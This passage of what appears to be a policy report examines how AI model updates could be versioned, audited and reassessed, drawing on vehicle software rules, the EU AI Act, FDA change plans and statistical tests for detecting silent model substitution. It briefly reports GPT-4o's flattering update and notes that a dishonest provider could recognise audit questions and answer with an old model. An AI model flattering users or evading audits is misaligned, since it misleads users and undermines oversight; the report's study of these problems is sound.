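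The company would support both with a register that lists, for each build, the version and hash of every component, the date, the purpose of the change, and the tests the company ran. The assessment identifier would usually refer to a safety evaluation instead of an approval.

Suppose a company runs a medical information service with a large model and a small one. The company has tested the large model on medical questions, but the small one only on simple requests such as translating a sentence. Neither model's weights change during March.

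| Date | System prompt | Router | Build | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Version 14 | Sends medical questions to the large model | 112 | A7 |
| 8 March | Version 15, which asks for shorter answers | Unchanged | 113 | A7 |
| 20 March | Unchanged | Sends easy medical questions to the small model | 114 | A8 |

On 8 March the company repeats its tests with the new prompt, and the results stay within the limits set in assessment A7. The service gets a new build number but keeps the assessment identifier A7. The new router requires a new assessment because the evidence in A7 does not cover medical answers from the small model. The company has evaluators test those answers before it introduces the router, and the service gets the identifier A8.

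A hospital that had recorded only model names would have seen no change all month. With both identifiers, its software could accept any build under A7 and alert someone when A8 appeared. If doctors complained on 10 March that the answers had become too brief, the company could compare builds 112 and 113 and know to examine the prompt first.

Each answer should include the identifiers, since companies often release changes gradually and two users may be on different builds at the same time. The server that produced the answer should supply them, calculating the hashes from the files it actually loaded. During Anthropic's routing fault in 2025, a label copied from the intended configuration would have looked correct on requests sent to the wrong servers. UN R156 addresses the same risk by requiring manufacturers to be able to check the software on the component itself.

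A different hash shows that a file has changed but not whether the change matters, so a corrected spelling mistake and a removed safety instruction look equally serious. Someone could also guess a short system prompt and confirm the guess by hashing it, unless the company adds a secret random string to the prompt before hashing. The larger problem is that an inspector can connect to a car, but the customer of a hosted model sees only what the company's servers send, so the company could report an identifier that does not match what it runs.

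### Checking a claimed identity from outside

Researchers have developed statistical tests that can check such claims from a model's answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes an early method for models with public weights. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model, sends the same prompts to it and to the commercial service, and compares the answers. Answers from the same model vary at random, so the test measures whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source do.

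In the main version, the similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or piece of a word). The test statistic is the average similarity within the first set, plus that within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. It is close to zero if the models are the same. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test's median detection rate for compressed or watermarked models was 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

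Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released. One company's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed technical shortcuts that could change the answers.

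A later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found that this method rarely detected compression in smaller models, with a success rate below 20% and usually near 5%, about what chance would give. It also reported large differences between two copies of the same model when one came from a reputable host, because the hosts' software differed. A company could therefore fail the test while serving the right weights.

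Another approach, the rank-based uniformity test, takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy for each prompt. It then ranks the service's answer among the others by the probability the model assigns to it (*DiFR*, 2025). If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so too many very high or very low ranks suggest that the service is running a different model.

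Both tests work less well when a company replaces only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies a service that secretly sends one request in ten to a cheaper model. Honest companies also use different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A test that allows for all these differences may be too tolerant to detect the substitution.

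Their method distinguishes the effect of an unusual setting from that of a substitute model. The auditor calculates how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, compared with that model's typical answers. An unusual setting shifts the scores of the whole batch, so the auditor first finds the temperature that best centres them. A substitute model leaves a few answers that still look odd, and the auditor counts those more than three standard deviations too improbable. The alarm threshold, set by running the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, was between five and eight odd answers out of 200.

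The test gave false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 endpoints with no substitution. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, it detected the one-in-ten substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. The two older tests, calibrated the same way and run on short answers, never detected the main substitutes.

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, which is also the substitution that matters most for version control. Mei and colleagues caught it only 33% of the time in one set of short answers. In one set of longer answers, they caught it at most 7% of the time, even when the previous release had written a quarter of the answers. The test also flagged an endpoint that openly added its own system prompt in 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones, so an alarm can reflect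 a change in the prompt rather than the weights.

Some unofficial resellers seem to substitute one model for another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. Eleven of 24 endpoints from three of these resellers failed a fingerprinting test, which compares their answers to specially written questions with those of known models. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

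Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as evidence of model substitution, but not proof, and they do not extend the result to the other 14 resellers. The result is also not evidence against the official services, which they used as the standard of comparison.

Outsiders have no copy of a closed model's weights to use as a trusted reference, so they can compare the service only with its own earlier answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for services that return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. The team sent the letter "x" every hour, asked for one token back and watched for lasting shifts in those probabilities. At GPT-4.1 prices, this costs about 14 cents a year for each endpoint.

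The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is some evidence that OpenAI keeps its promise about snapshots, at least for the models that return probabilities. When they asked four hosting companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

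Most services don't return probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, worked around this by searching for prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two first words. With randomness turned down, the model still alternates between them, but a tiny change to the weights usually makes it favour one. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and saw lasting changes in eight. The hosting company Together AI explained one of these in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion.

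Neither monitoring method can distinguish new weights from new hardware or a new system prompt, but both would be more useful when combined with a register. If monitors detect a lasting change on a day when the build identifier stayed the same, either the company has made an unrecorded change or its system has developed a fault, and an auditor knows which day's records to ask for. A dishonest company might recognise the test questions and answer them with the old model, so auditors would need to vary the questions.

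### Public registries

Several industries use government registries to hold their records. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national registries for frontier models. Developers would register a model before releasing it and report its size, the computing power and data used in training, a broad description of its design, its security measures and its test results. The registry would not be a licensing system, but governments would fine companies that failed to register. Businesses would have to check that the models they used were registered.

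Developers would review their entries twice a year, and could group related models and keep full information only on the most capable. This would limit paperwork and give a government a reasonable picture of which models exist and who is responsible for them. But twice-yearly reviews would be too slow to track updates. OpenAI released and withdrew its April 2025 version of GPT-4o within a week, so a review could have missed it. Most of the proposed entries, such as the model's size, would also stay the same when a company changed a prompt or a router.

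A registry could instead hold each service's current assessment identifier, which would seldom change. The company would keep the full list of builds and produce it on request, much as manufacturers already do with their records under UN R156. The government would avoid collecting thousands of minor entries but could still find out what was running on a given day.

### When an update is worth announcing

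Developers who keep a complete record of updates must still decide which changes to tell users about. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) consider updates that are too small to need a new legal assessment but still affect how people should use a system. They call the problem "update opacity", meaning that users cannot understand why the same input now gives a different output. Announcing every change would not solve it, because busy users would stop reading the notices.

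One proposal uses a numerical threshold to decide when to notify users of an update. The provider chooses measures of how well the system works, such as accuracy, robustness and the quality of human oversight, and records their values when the system is first deployed. After each update, it calculates the distance between the new values and the original ones. If the distance exceeds a set limit, the provider tells users, even if the system still meets its legal requirements.

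The proposal's example is a hypothetical system that advises doctors on whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. After eight months, new software in the hospitals' scanners alters the images, and the provider retrains the model. Overall accuracy rises slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Doctors who have learned when to trust the system would not expect this change. Under the proposal, a short banner would warn them that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ. The banner would link to a summary, and auditors would have a full technical log. The hospital would also confirm that it had received the notice.

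Whether the rule works depends on which measures are used. Suppose accuracy in this example rises from 94% to 95%, transfers of patients over 75 rise from 20% to 29%, and the limit is five percentage points. A provider that measures only accuracy finds a one-point change and sends no notice, while one that adds up the changes in both measures gets ten points and has to send it. The rule would also have missed the flattery in GPT-4o, because OpenAI was not measuring it.

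Comparing each version with the original prevents a provider from avoiding disclosure by splitting a large change into many small ones. But if the provider later restored the original stroke model, the distance would fall to zero and the rule would require no notice, even though doctors had got used to the new version. The provider should therefore also compare each update with the last version it told users about.

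### Trade secrets and attackers

AI companies can object that detailed records would reveal trade secrets. A system prompt may have taken months to develop, and competitors may learn from a router's rules how a company keeps its costs down. Attackers could also use the records. If a company notes that it has just strengthened its filter against a particular trick, attackers can infer that the trick probably works on services that haven't been fixed.

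UN R156 balances disclosure and confidentiality by giving the approval authority and drivers different information. Manufacturers and their suppliers must give the authority the information it needs for its checks, even when intellectual property rights cover that information, and the authority must keep it confidential. Drivers are told about changes to the car's functions. An AI company could likewise publish its version identifiers and a plain description of each important change, and show its prompts, filter rules and test results only to a regulator or an independent auditor.

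This answers most of the objection about trade secrets, if the auditor can keep them secret. The security objection is stronger for the details of a safeguard than for the fact that something has changed. Anyone can already monitor some services for changes at a cost of cents a year, so a company gains little protection by hiding the date of an update. It may have good reason to withhold the description of a security fix until the fix has reached all its servers. UN R156 lets a manufacturer describe an update's purpose only as security. The build identifier could still change on the day of the fix, so that a customer whose product stopped working would know the update might be the cause.

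## Deciding which changes need a new assessment

An assessment identifier such as A7 is useful only with a sensible rule for when to replace it. If the rule is too loose, the identifier keeps pointing to evidence that no longer describes the service, and if it is too strict, evaluators spend time reassessing trivial changes such as spelling corrections. UN R156 contains a written test for this decision. AI laws have begun to set tests too, but most leave the threshold vague or let the company choose it.

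### The impact test in UN R156

Paragraphs 7.1.1.8 to 7.1.1.10 of UN R156 require the manufacturer to assess each software update and record what it will affect. The manufacturer first checks whether the update changes any parameter that defines a type-approved system or that the authority used to approve that system. Drive Pilot's original top speed of 60 km/h is this kind of parameter.

The manufacturer then has to determine whether the update adds, alters or enables any function that was missing or switched off at the time of approval, or changes or disables anything else that legislation defines. It must consider whether the approval file needs new entries, whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, and whether the change affects the approval itself. The word "enable" matters because a manufacturer can build a feature into a car and switch it on later with an update that contains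 hardly any new code. An AI company does something similar when it gives customers access to a tool that the model could already use.

The assessment also covers any other system the car needs to operate safely, even one without its own approval. For this part, the manufacturer compares the car's functions with those it had at registration, which may differ from those at approval.

Suppose a manufacturer improves its camera software so that the dashboard shows lane markings more clearly. The display has no approval, but the steering assistance uses the same software. UN R156 requires the manufacturer to identify such dependencies, so the manufacturer has to check whether the tests behind the steering approval still cover the car. The tests may no longer cover it if the steering now reacts to faint markings that it used to ignore.

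The manufacturer first judges whether a change affects the approved performance or documents. If it finds that the change does, the authority decides whether to confirm, extend or refuse the approval. Paragraph 8.1 of UN R156 sets out this procedure for approvals under that regulation, and the regulations on steering, braking and other systems have similar clauses. The authority may never see an update that the manufacturer considers irrelevant to the approval, unless it inspects the manufacturer's update records.

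The Tesla and Mercedes updates both altered a function, but only the update to Mercedes's Drive Pilot needed an approval extension, because tests of a car at 60 km/h are weak evidence of how it behaves at 95 km/h. A changed function is a reason to look more closely, but the need for a new assessment depends mostly on what the old tests covered.

That question is also the easiest part of the test to apply to AI models, because it does not depend on legal parameters such as a top speed, which AI rules lack. An evaluator can record which model, system prompt, tools and filters were used in the tests, so that anyone can check whether a proposed change falls outside that setup.

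### What vehicle regulators have left open

Updating registered cars is difficult when the rules or the hardware have changed since the cars were built. For example, a manufacturer may want to correct the braking software in its 2023 cars after the braking regulation has become stricter and the factory has switched to a new sensor. An approval based on the current rules and hardware would suit new cars, but the old ones might be unable to meet its requirements.

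*Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026), published by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum, would change 13 regulations to deal with this. A manufacturer could in these cases apply for a separate approval for the software of registered vehicles, and the authority would avoid repeating tests where possible. The numbering of such approvals is also unsettled. In November 2025, an action plan listed by GlobalAutoRegs called for a numbering system for extensions that cover software updates, and the experts were still discussing it in May 2026.

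AI companies face a similar choice when they repair an old snapshot. If a fixed 2024 model had to pass every test introduced since, the company would have a reason to leave the fault alone. But if the 2024 tests were always enough, it could keep an outdated model on sale for years by calling each new version a repair.

Vehicle regulators have also postponed deciding which updates to automated driving systems need a new assessment, and these systems have more in common with AI models than brakes do. UN R185 relies heavily on the manufacturer's safety case, and an update may weaken a safety argument without changing any fixed parameter. UNECE's *ADS IWG*, a work plan that GlobalAutoRegs dates to 13 May 2026, lists "system updates and thresholds" among the topics for later. Another version, UNECE's *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond*, still includes system updates and has a schedule running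 past June, when the forum adopted the regulation. The UN therefore does not yet have a finished threshold for automated driving software that AI regulators could borrow.

China uses a simpler trigger. In February 2025 its industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice requiring carmakers to file wireless updates with the ministry, and to get approval before releasing any that involve automated driving functions. Because the need for approval depends on which functions an update involves, a manufacturer cannot avoid review by predicting that the effect will be small. But a minor correction to the driving software has to wait for approval just as a new function does.

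### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment under a test much like the one for vehicles, but only for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. Before such a system goes on sale, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider of a learning system determined in advance. If a different company made the substantial modification, that company becomes the provider.

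These duties do not apply yet. In May 2026 the EU's lawmakers agreed on a package, the Digital Omnibus, that postpones the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives this timetable, but the European think tank CERRE published it in June, before the package was formally adopted. Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, which is relevant when weighing its warnings against broad triggers for new assessments.

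CERRE tests the definition on a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. Unless the original assessment covered all this, it is probably a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer retrains the system on the past year's applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
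- The retailer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version, which noticeably changes its accuracy.

The last case will be common, because many products depend on another company's model. Whether a change needs a new assessment depends partly on how broadly the vendor wrote its first one. A broad assessment costs more at the start but leaves room for later changes, so providers can influence how often they need another.

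A second example from CERRE involves a hospital with systems from four vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system within its planned limits, and accuracy improves for elderly patients. But the alarms may get worse, because the ward system now receives scores unlike those in its own tests. Nobody has changed the ward system, and no single update counts as a substantial modification. A carmaker has to trace such dependencies within its own vehicle, but no vendor in the hospital can see the whole chain.

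CERRE wants the EU's AI Office to publish criteria for when a change needs a new assessment, lists of changes that do and don't qualify, and worked examples that engineers can use. It points to guidance on medical software, which includes a flowchart. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, companies doing a new assessment do not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect.

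It is also unclear when the duty begins. Companies often test a new version by giving it to some users of an existing service and comparing the results. The Act exempts research and testing before a product is placed on the market, but excludes "testing in real-world conditions" from that exemption. As CERRE notes, such a trial could count either as development of the new version or as deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, a provider of a high-risk system might have to finish its assessment before running the trial meant to supply some of the evidence.

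### Triggers for general-purpose models

General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so the definition of substantial modification does not fit them well. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use computing power instead. A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission uses this threshold as a proxy for what CERRE summarises as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

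Few downstream developers will come close to this threshold. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of data. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold, a third of that, is 2 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning all the weights on a billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than one six-thousandth of the threshold.

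The guidelines treat the original developer differently. They count a model's lifecycle from the start of its large initial training run, and they treat anything the developer does to it later, before or after release, as work on the same model. The developer's duties continue throughout, but an update does not create a new model with new duties, however much training it involves.

The EU's code of practice, which developers of the most capable models can sign to show that they comply with the Act, therefore largely determines when a model needs reassessment. A signatory sends the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been materially undermined, for example because further training, new tools or more computing power per answer have made the model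 more capable, or because a serious incident has occurred. If the signatory is making the change deliberately, it must complete the new risk assessment before release. Signatories also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as models that have not changed.

The code sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks the company has already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick tests relevant to the risk in question, apart from negligible differences. These tests measure abilities such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, so a higher score counts against the model. The company must also know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

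This is similar to asking, under UN R156, whether old test results still cover the vehicle. But under UN R156 an authority can refuse an extension, whereas the code does not require the AI Office's agreement before release.

### American rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but the largest developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

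This gives the company more freedom than a vehicle manufacturer has, but it makes the criterion public. If a framework counted only increases in dangerous capabilities, readers could see that an update that caused a model to flatter its users would not need a report. They could also compare the framework with what the company later did. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers revised to follow California's law closely, is due to take effect in January 2027.

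A federal executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this is a licensing system in practice, partly because the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that same month. The administration has not released the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether a changed version of a released model counts as a release. A 30-day review might work for a new model every few months, but it would be much harder to fit around a service that changes every week.

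### Compute, declared functions and measured behaviour

Most of these rules rely on the amount of training, what the company says the product does, or how the model behaves. The table applies each kind of trigger to changes like those AI companies have made.

| Change | Compute | Declared function | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company trains a model for months on new data | Yes, if above the threshold | Only if it announces a new use | Probably |
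| OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Very unlikely | No | Yes, with a test for flattery |
| Length limits in Claude Code's system prompt | No | No | Yes, with a wide enough set of tests |
| Web search added to a chatbot | No | Yes | Only if the tests use the search tool |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | No | No | Yes, if the answers change enough |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | No | No | Only with tests of the live service |

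A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an auditor can check it against hardware records. But compute is a poor guide to changes that need little or no training. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, listed measures that might predict how much a modification will affect behaviour, including its cost, computing power and data. None of these applied to compression, for which the only useful measure was how strongly the developer had compressed the weights.

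They also stressed that adding knowledge or skills to a model is much harder than removing them. A compute threshold is therefore likely to be least useful when a small amount of training removes something valuable, such as the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

A better proxy may be possible for each common method. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest experiments such as compressing several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits and measuring how much each one's abilities change. If the number of bits reliably predicts the change, a regulator could set a limit in bits and spare companies the full tests. Until someone has done those experiments, the one-third rule is best understood as a way to decide who is responsible for a heavily retrained model. It gives little indication of whether old safety evidence still applies.

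Declared functions work better for tools, since a company knows when it is adding web search or access to a user's email, and evaluators can test the model with the new tool before release. But a general-purpose model can take on tasks that nobody declared. CERRE gives the example of an AI agent, connected to a company's systems, that starts contributing to hiring decisions although nobody deployed it for that. A list of declared functions also does not cover faults or shifts in tone.

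Behavioural tests can catch most of the changes in the table, but only if they cover the right behaviour and the right part of the service. Pacchiardi and colleagues focus on the model and leave open how far a regulator should consider the system around it. They treat better prompts, tools and different ways of choosing the output text as leaving the underlying model unchanged. They also say that a new method of calculation cannot change behaviour if the results are identical. Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 show that engineers may believe the results are equivalent when they aren't, so it is safer to test the whole service.

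### Measuring how far a model has changed

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to compare a model with its modified version. For both, evaluators estimate each version's ability in four broad areas of cognition, based on how difficult a task it can handle in each. The L1 distance adds up the differences between the versions across the four areas, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. The Chebyshev distance counts only the largest single difference.

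The choice of distance measure affects which updates need attention. Suppose a model starts at level 3.0 in all four areas. One update raises each area by 0.2, which gives an L1 distance of 0.8 and a Chebyshev distance of 0.2. Another update raises a single area by 0.6, so both distances are 0.6. A limit of 0.7 on the L1 distance would flag only the broad, shallow improvement, while a limit of 0.5 on the Chebyshev distance would flag only the sharp one.

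Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the L1 distance because successive changes in the same direction add up. Five updates that each raise one ability by 0.3 put the model 1.5 away from the version that evaluators assessed. For high-risk systems, CERRE suggests periodically checking whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would add to the compliance burden.

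Ability profiles have a serious weakness for this purpose because a model can become more dangerous or less reliable without becoming more or less able. GPT-4o did well on automated ability tests even after it had become too flattering, so the distance between its profiles before and after the change might have been small. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of tendencies but leave the details to future work.

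The second method compares the two versions' answers to individual questions. Take a test of 1,000 questions on which a model's accuracy rises from 80% to 82% after an update. The two-point gain suggests that little has changed. But the update could have turned 50 right answers wrong and 70 wrong answers right:

| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the update | 750 | 50 | 800 |
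| Wrong before the update | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The outcome has changed on 120 questions, although the net gain is only 20. Whether this matters depends on where the new errors are. Suppose 100 of the questions concern drug doses and the old version got 90 of them right. If 30 of the 50 new errors fall in this group and none of the improvements do, accuracy on drug doses drops from 90% to 60% while the overall score goes up. A hospital would want a new assessment, but a rule based only on average accuracy would not require one.

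Some of the 120 changes may be due to chance, so the evaluator should run the old version twice and count how many outcomes differ between those runs. If 110 differ, the update has had little visible effect on this test, but if only 15 differ, the update has had a real effect. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain. If each changed outcome were equally likely to be an improvement or a new error, a split at least as uneven as 70 to 50 would occur about 8% of the time.

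### CAPA

Counting changed outcomes misses cases in which the two versions choose different wrong answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend a measure that includes these cases, Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025. CAPA applies to multiple-choice tests and uses the probability that each version assigns to each option.

For every question, the evaluator multiplies the two versions' probabilities for option A, does the same for each other option, and adds the results. The sum is the chance that the two versions would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The evaluator then calculates the agreement to expect from two unrelated models that give the correct option the same average probabilities as these two and divide the rest evenly among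 the wrong options. The formula is:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than between unrelated models, and negative scores mean less than that.

When a service does not reveal probabilities, the evaluator can give the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0. In the example above, suppose each question has four options and the two versions choose the same wrong option on 100 of the 130 questions that both get wrong. They then agree on 850 questions, so the observed agreement is 0.85. The expected agreement is 0.80 × 0.82 + (0.20 × 0.18) ÷ 3 = 0.668, where 3 is the number of wrong options per question. CAPA is therefore 0.182 ÷ 0.332, or about 0.55, which is far below 1 for an update that looks like a two-point improvement.

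Regulators would have trouble turning this into a single legal limit, because the limit would have to depend on the test. For example, both versions could score 98% on an easier test of 1,000 questions, with 10 right answers turning wrong and 10 wrong ones turning right. If they chose the same answer on the other 980 questions, CAPA would be about 0.49, lower than in the first example, even though only 20 outcomes had changed. Two unrelated models would agree on about 96% of such a test, so each disagreement has a large effect on the score.

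An unchanged model can also have a CAPA well below 1 when compared with itself. If it gives the right option a probability of 70% on every question and each of three wrong options 10%, its CAPA is 0. Again, it makes sense to compare the old version's score against the new version with its score against itself.

CAPA's larger limitation is that it was designed for multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues proposed an extension to other kinds of answer but did not test it, and the extension would not measure whether a paragraph is flattering. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer ability profiles for deciding whether a general-purpose model has become a new model, which depends on broad change. Comparing individual answers seems more useful for deciding whether old safety evidence still holds, because evaluators can choose questions on the exact subject of the evidence. Pacchiardi and colleagues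 do not set a threshold for either decision because they consider that a matter of policy.

### How much scrutiny each update should get

Even a good trigger creates too much work if every update that sets it off needs a full assessment. The Future Society proposes sorting updates into tiers by type, with full risk assessments for the types most likely to increase systemic risk and lighter checks for the rest. Companies know what type of update they are preparing, so they can plan the work.

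But the upper tier could be very large. If every type of update that could raise risk required a full assessment, a company making 40 updates a year would need about 24 assessments, or roughly one every two weeks, based on the 61.1% share in The Future Society's study. Assessments that frequent would have to be shallow, and evaluators would spend time on updates, such as a new phone app, that might not change the model's answers.

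An update's type can also make it seem safer than it is. A change to a model's personality, for example, sounds harmless but may not be. It would be better for the type to set the minimum level of scrutiny and for test results to raise it. A new tool would always get a targeted assessment, because the old tests did not include it. Any other update would go through a standard set of comparisons with the last assessed version, and an unusual result would lead to a closer look. The phone app would need a study of who the new users are, but not a repeat of the tests on biological weapons.

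### A fast route for safety fixes

The strongest practical objection to mandatory re-assessment is that it can delay urgent repairs. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt the Sunday the flattery problem became clear. If OpenAI had needed an evaluator's report first, millions of people would have kept receiving faulty answers while it waited. A company might also put off small safety improvements if each one meant weeks of paperwork. This is one reason CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the substantial modification rules.

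Some triggers avoid part of this problem because they depend on whether risk has gone up. Under the EU code, a company updates its model report when its case for acceptable risk has become weaker, and a genuine safety fix should make that case stronger. UN R156 and the AI Act's definition of substantial modification apply to changes whether they raise or lower risk. Tesla took its smaller speed margin to RDW even though the new limit was more cautious.

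There are still good reasons to review changes intended as improvements. The company may think a change makes the model better when it makes it worse, as OpenAI did when it launched the flattering version of GPT-4o. A safeguard against one harm can also cause another. For example, a filter that blocks advice on poisons may stop a parent from finding out what to do when a child has swallowed bleach.

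A fast route could allow the company to release a fix immediately and complete the assessment afterwards. It should cover only changes that add no functions and either return the service to a previously assessed state or restrict what it does. The company would change the build identifier, notify the regulator the same day and run its standard comparisons within a few days, including tests of whether the fix blocks legitimate requests. If it missed the deadline, it would have to withdraw the fix or limit the affected feature until it finished the tests.

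The company would also have to release the fix separately, so that it couldn't attach a new feature to an urgent repair and avoid the normal assessment for both. Few of the updates that companies announce are mainly about safety or security, so if a company started using the fast route for a third of its updates, the regulator would have good reason to ask for the records.

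## Changes approved in advance

A regulator can also approve a change before the company has made it. The company describes the updates it expects to make, the tests they must pass and the results they must achieve, and the regulator reviews this plan together with the product. The company can then release any update that fits the plan without applying again.

The clearest example of approving changes in advance comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including software that helps doctors diagnose disease. Vehicle rules have no full equivalent.

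### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Significant changes usually need a new submission. This suits a hip implant, but developers expect to retrain AI software. In 2019 the FDA therefore proposed the predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes, with tests and limits, for the agency to approve in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

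The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts as the FDA's December 2024 version, which explains them at length:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often the manufacturer expects to make changes, whether the software will make them automatically, and whether every device will get the same ones.
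- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer fixes the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what happens if the manufacturer makes all of them.

The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original and the most recent one. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. It can repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan.

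One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original's. In one scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs to file a new submission before offering this as a feature, because the plan contains no tests for predictions.

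A plan cannot change a device's intended use, and the FDA generally expects the device to serve the same patients and conditions. Under its plan, software that helps doctors assess skin lesions could start accepting photos from more smartphones, but a version for patients to use themselves would need a new submission. The manufacturer also has to follow its own protocol. If it makes a planned change but judges the results against a different standard from the one it promised, it has to apply again. Selling a device that departs from its plan can be illegal, and the FDA can seize the device or go to court. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new review.

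### How often manufacturers use them

Before these plans, manufacturers seldom reported retraining their models. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined 416 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by mid-2023. Manufacturers had reported updating 101 of them, but retraining only six on new data. The true number may be higher, because the manufacturers of 22 devices did not specify how they had changed the model. The most common update, made to 55 devices, added a task, such as finding fractures in ankles as well as wrists. Wu and colleagues suggest that companies had more to gain from advertising new features than from improving old ones.

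Retraining a model for one hospital can also make it worse at another. Wu and colleagues trained models to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays from one hospital, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 X-rays from another. Each model's score was the probability that it ranked a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One model's score rose from 0.645 to 0.883 at the new hospital but fell from 0.835 to 0.691 at the original one. On average, the models gained 0.075 at the new hospital and lost 0.176 at the original. A manufacturer that tested only at the new hospital would have reported a success and missed the loss. Engineers call this loss catastrophic forgetting, and mixing older cases into the new training data can reduce it, according to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues,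 2024).

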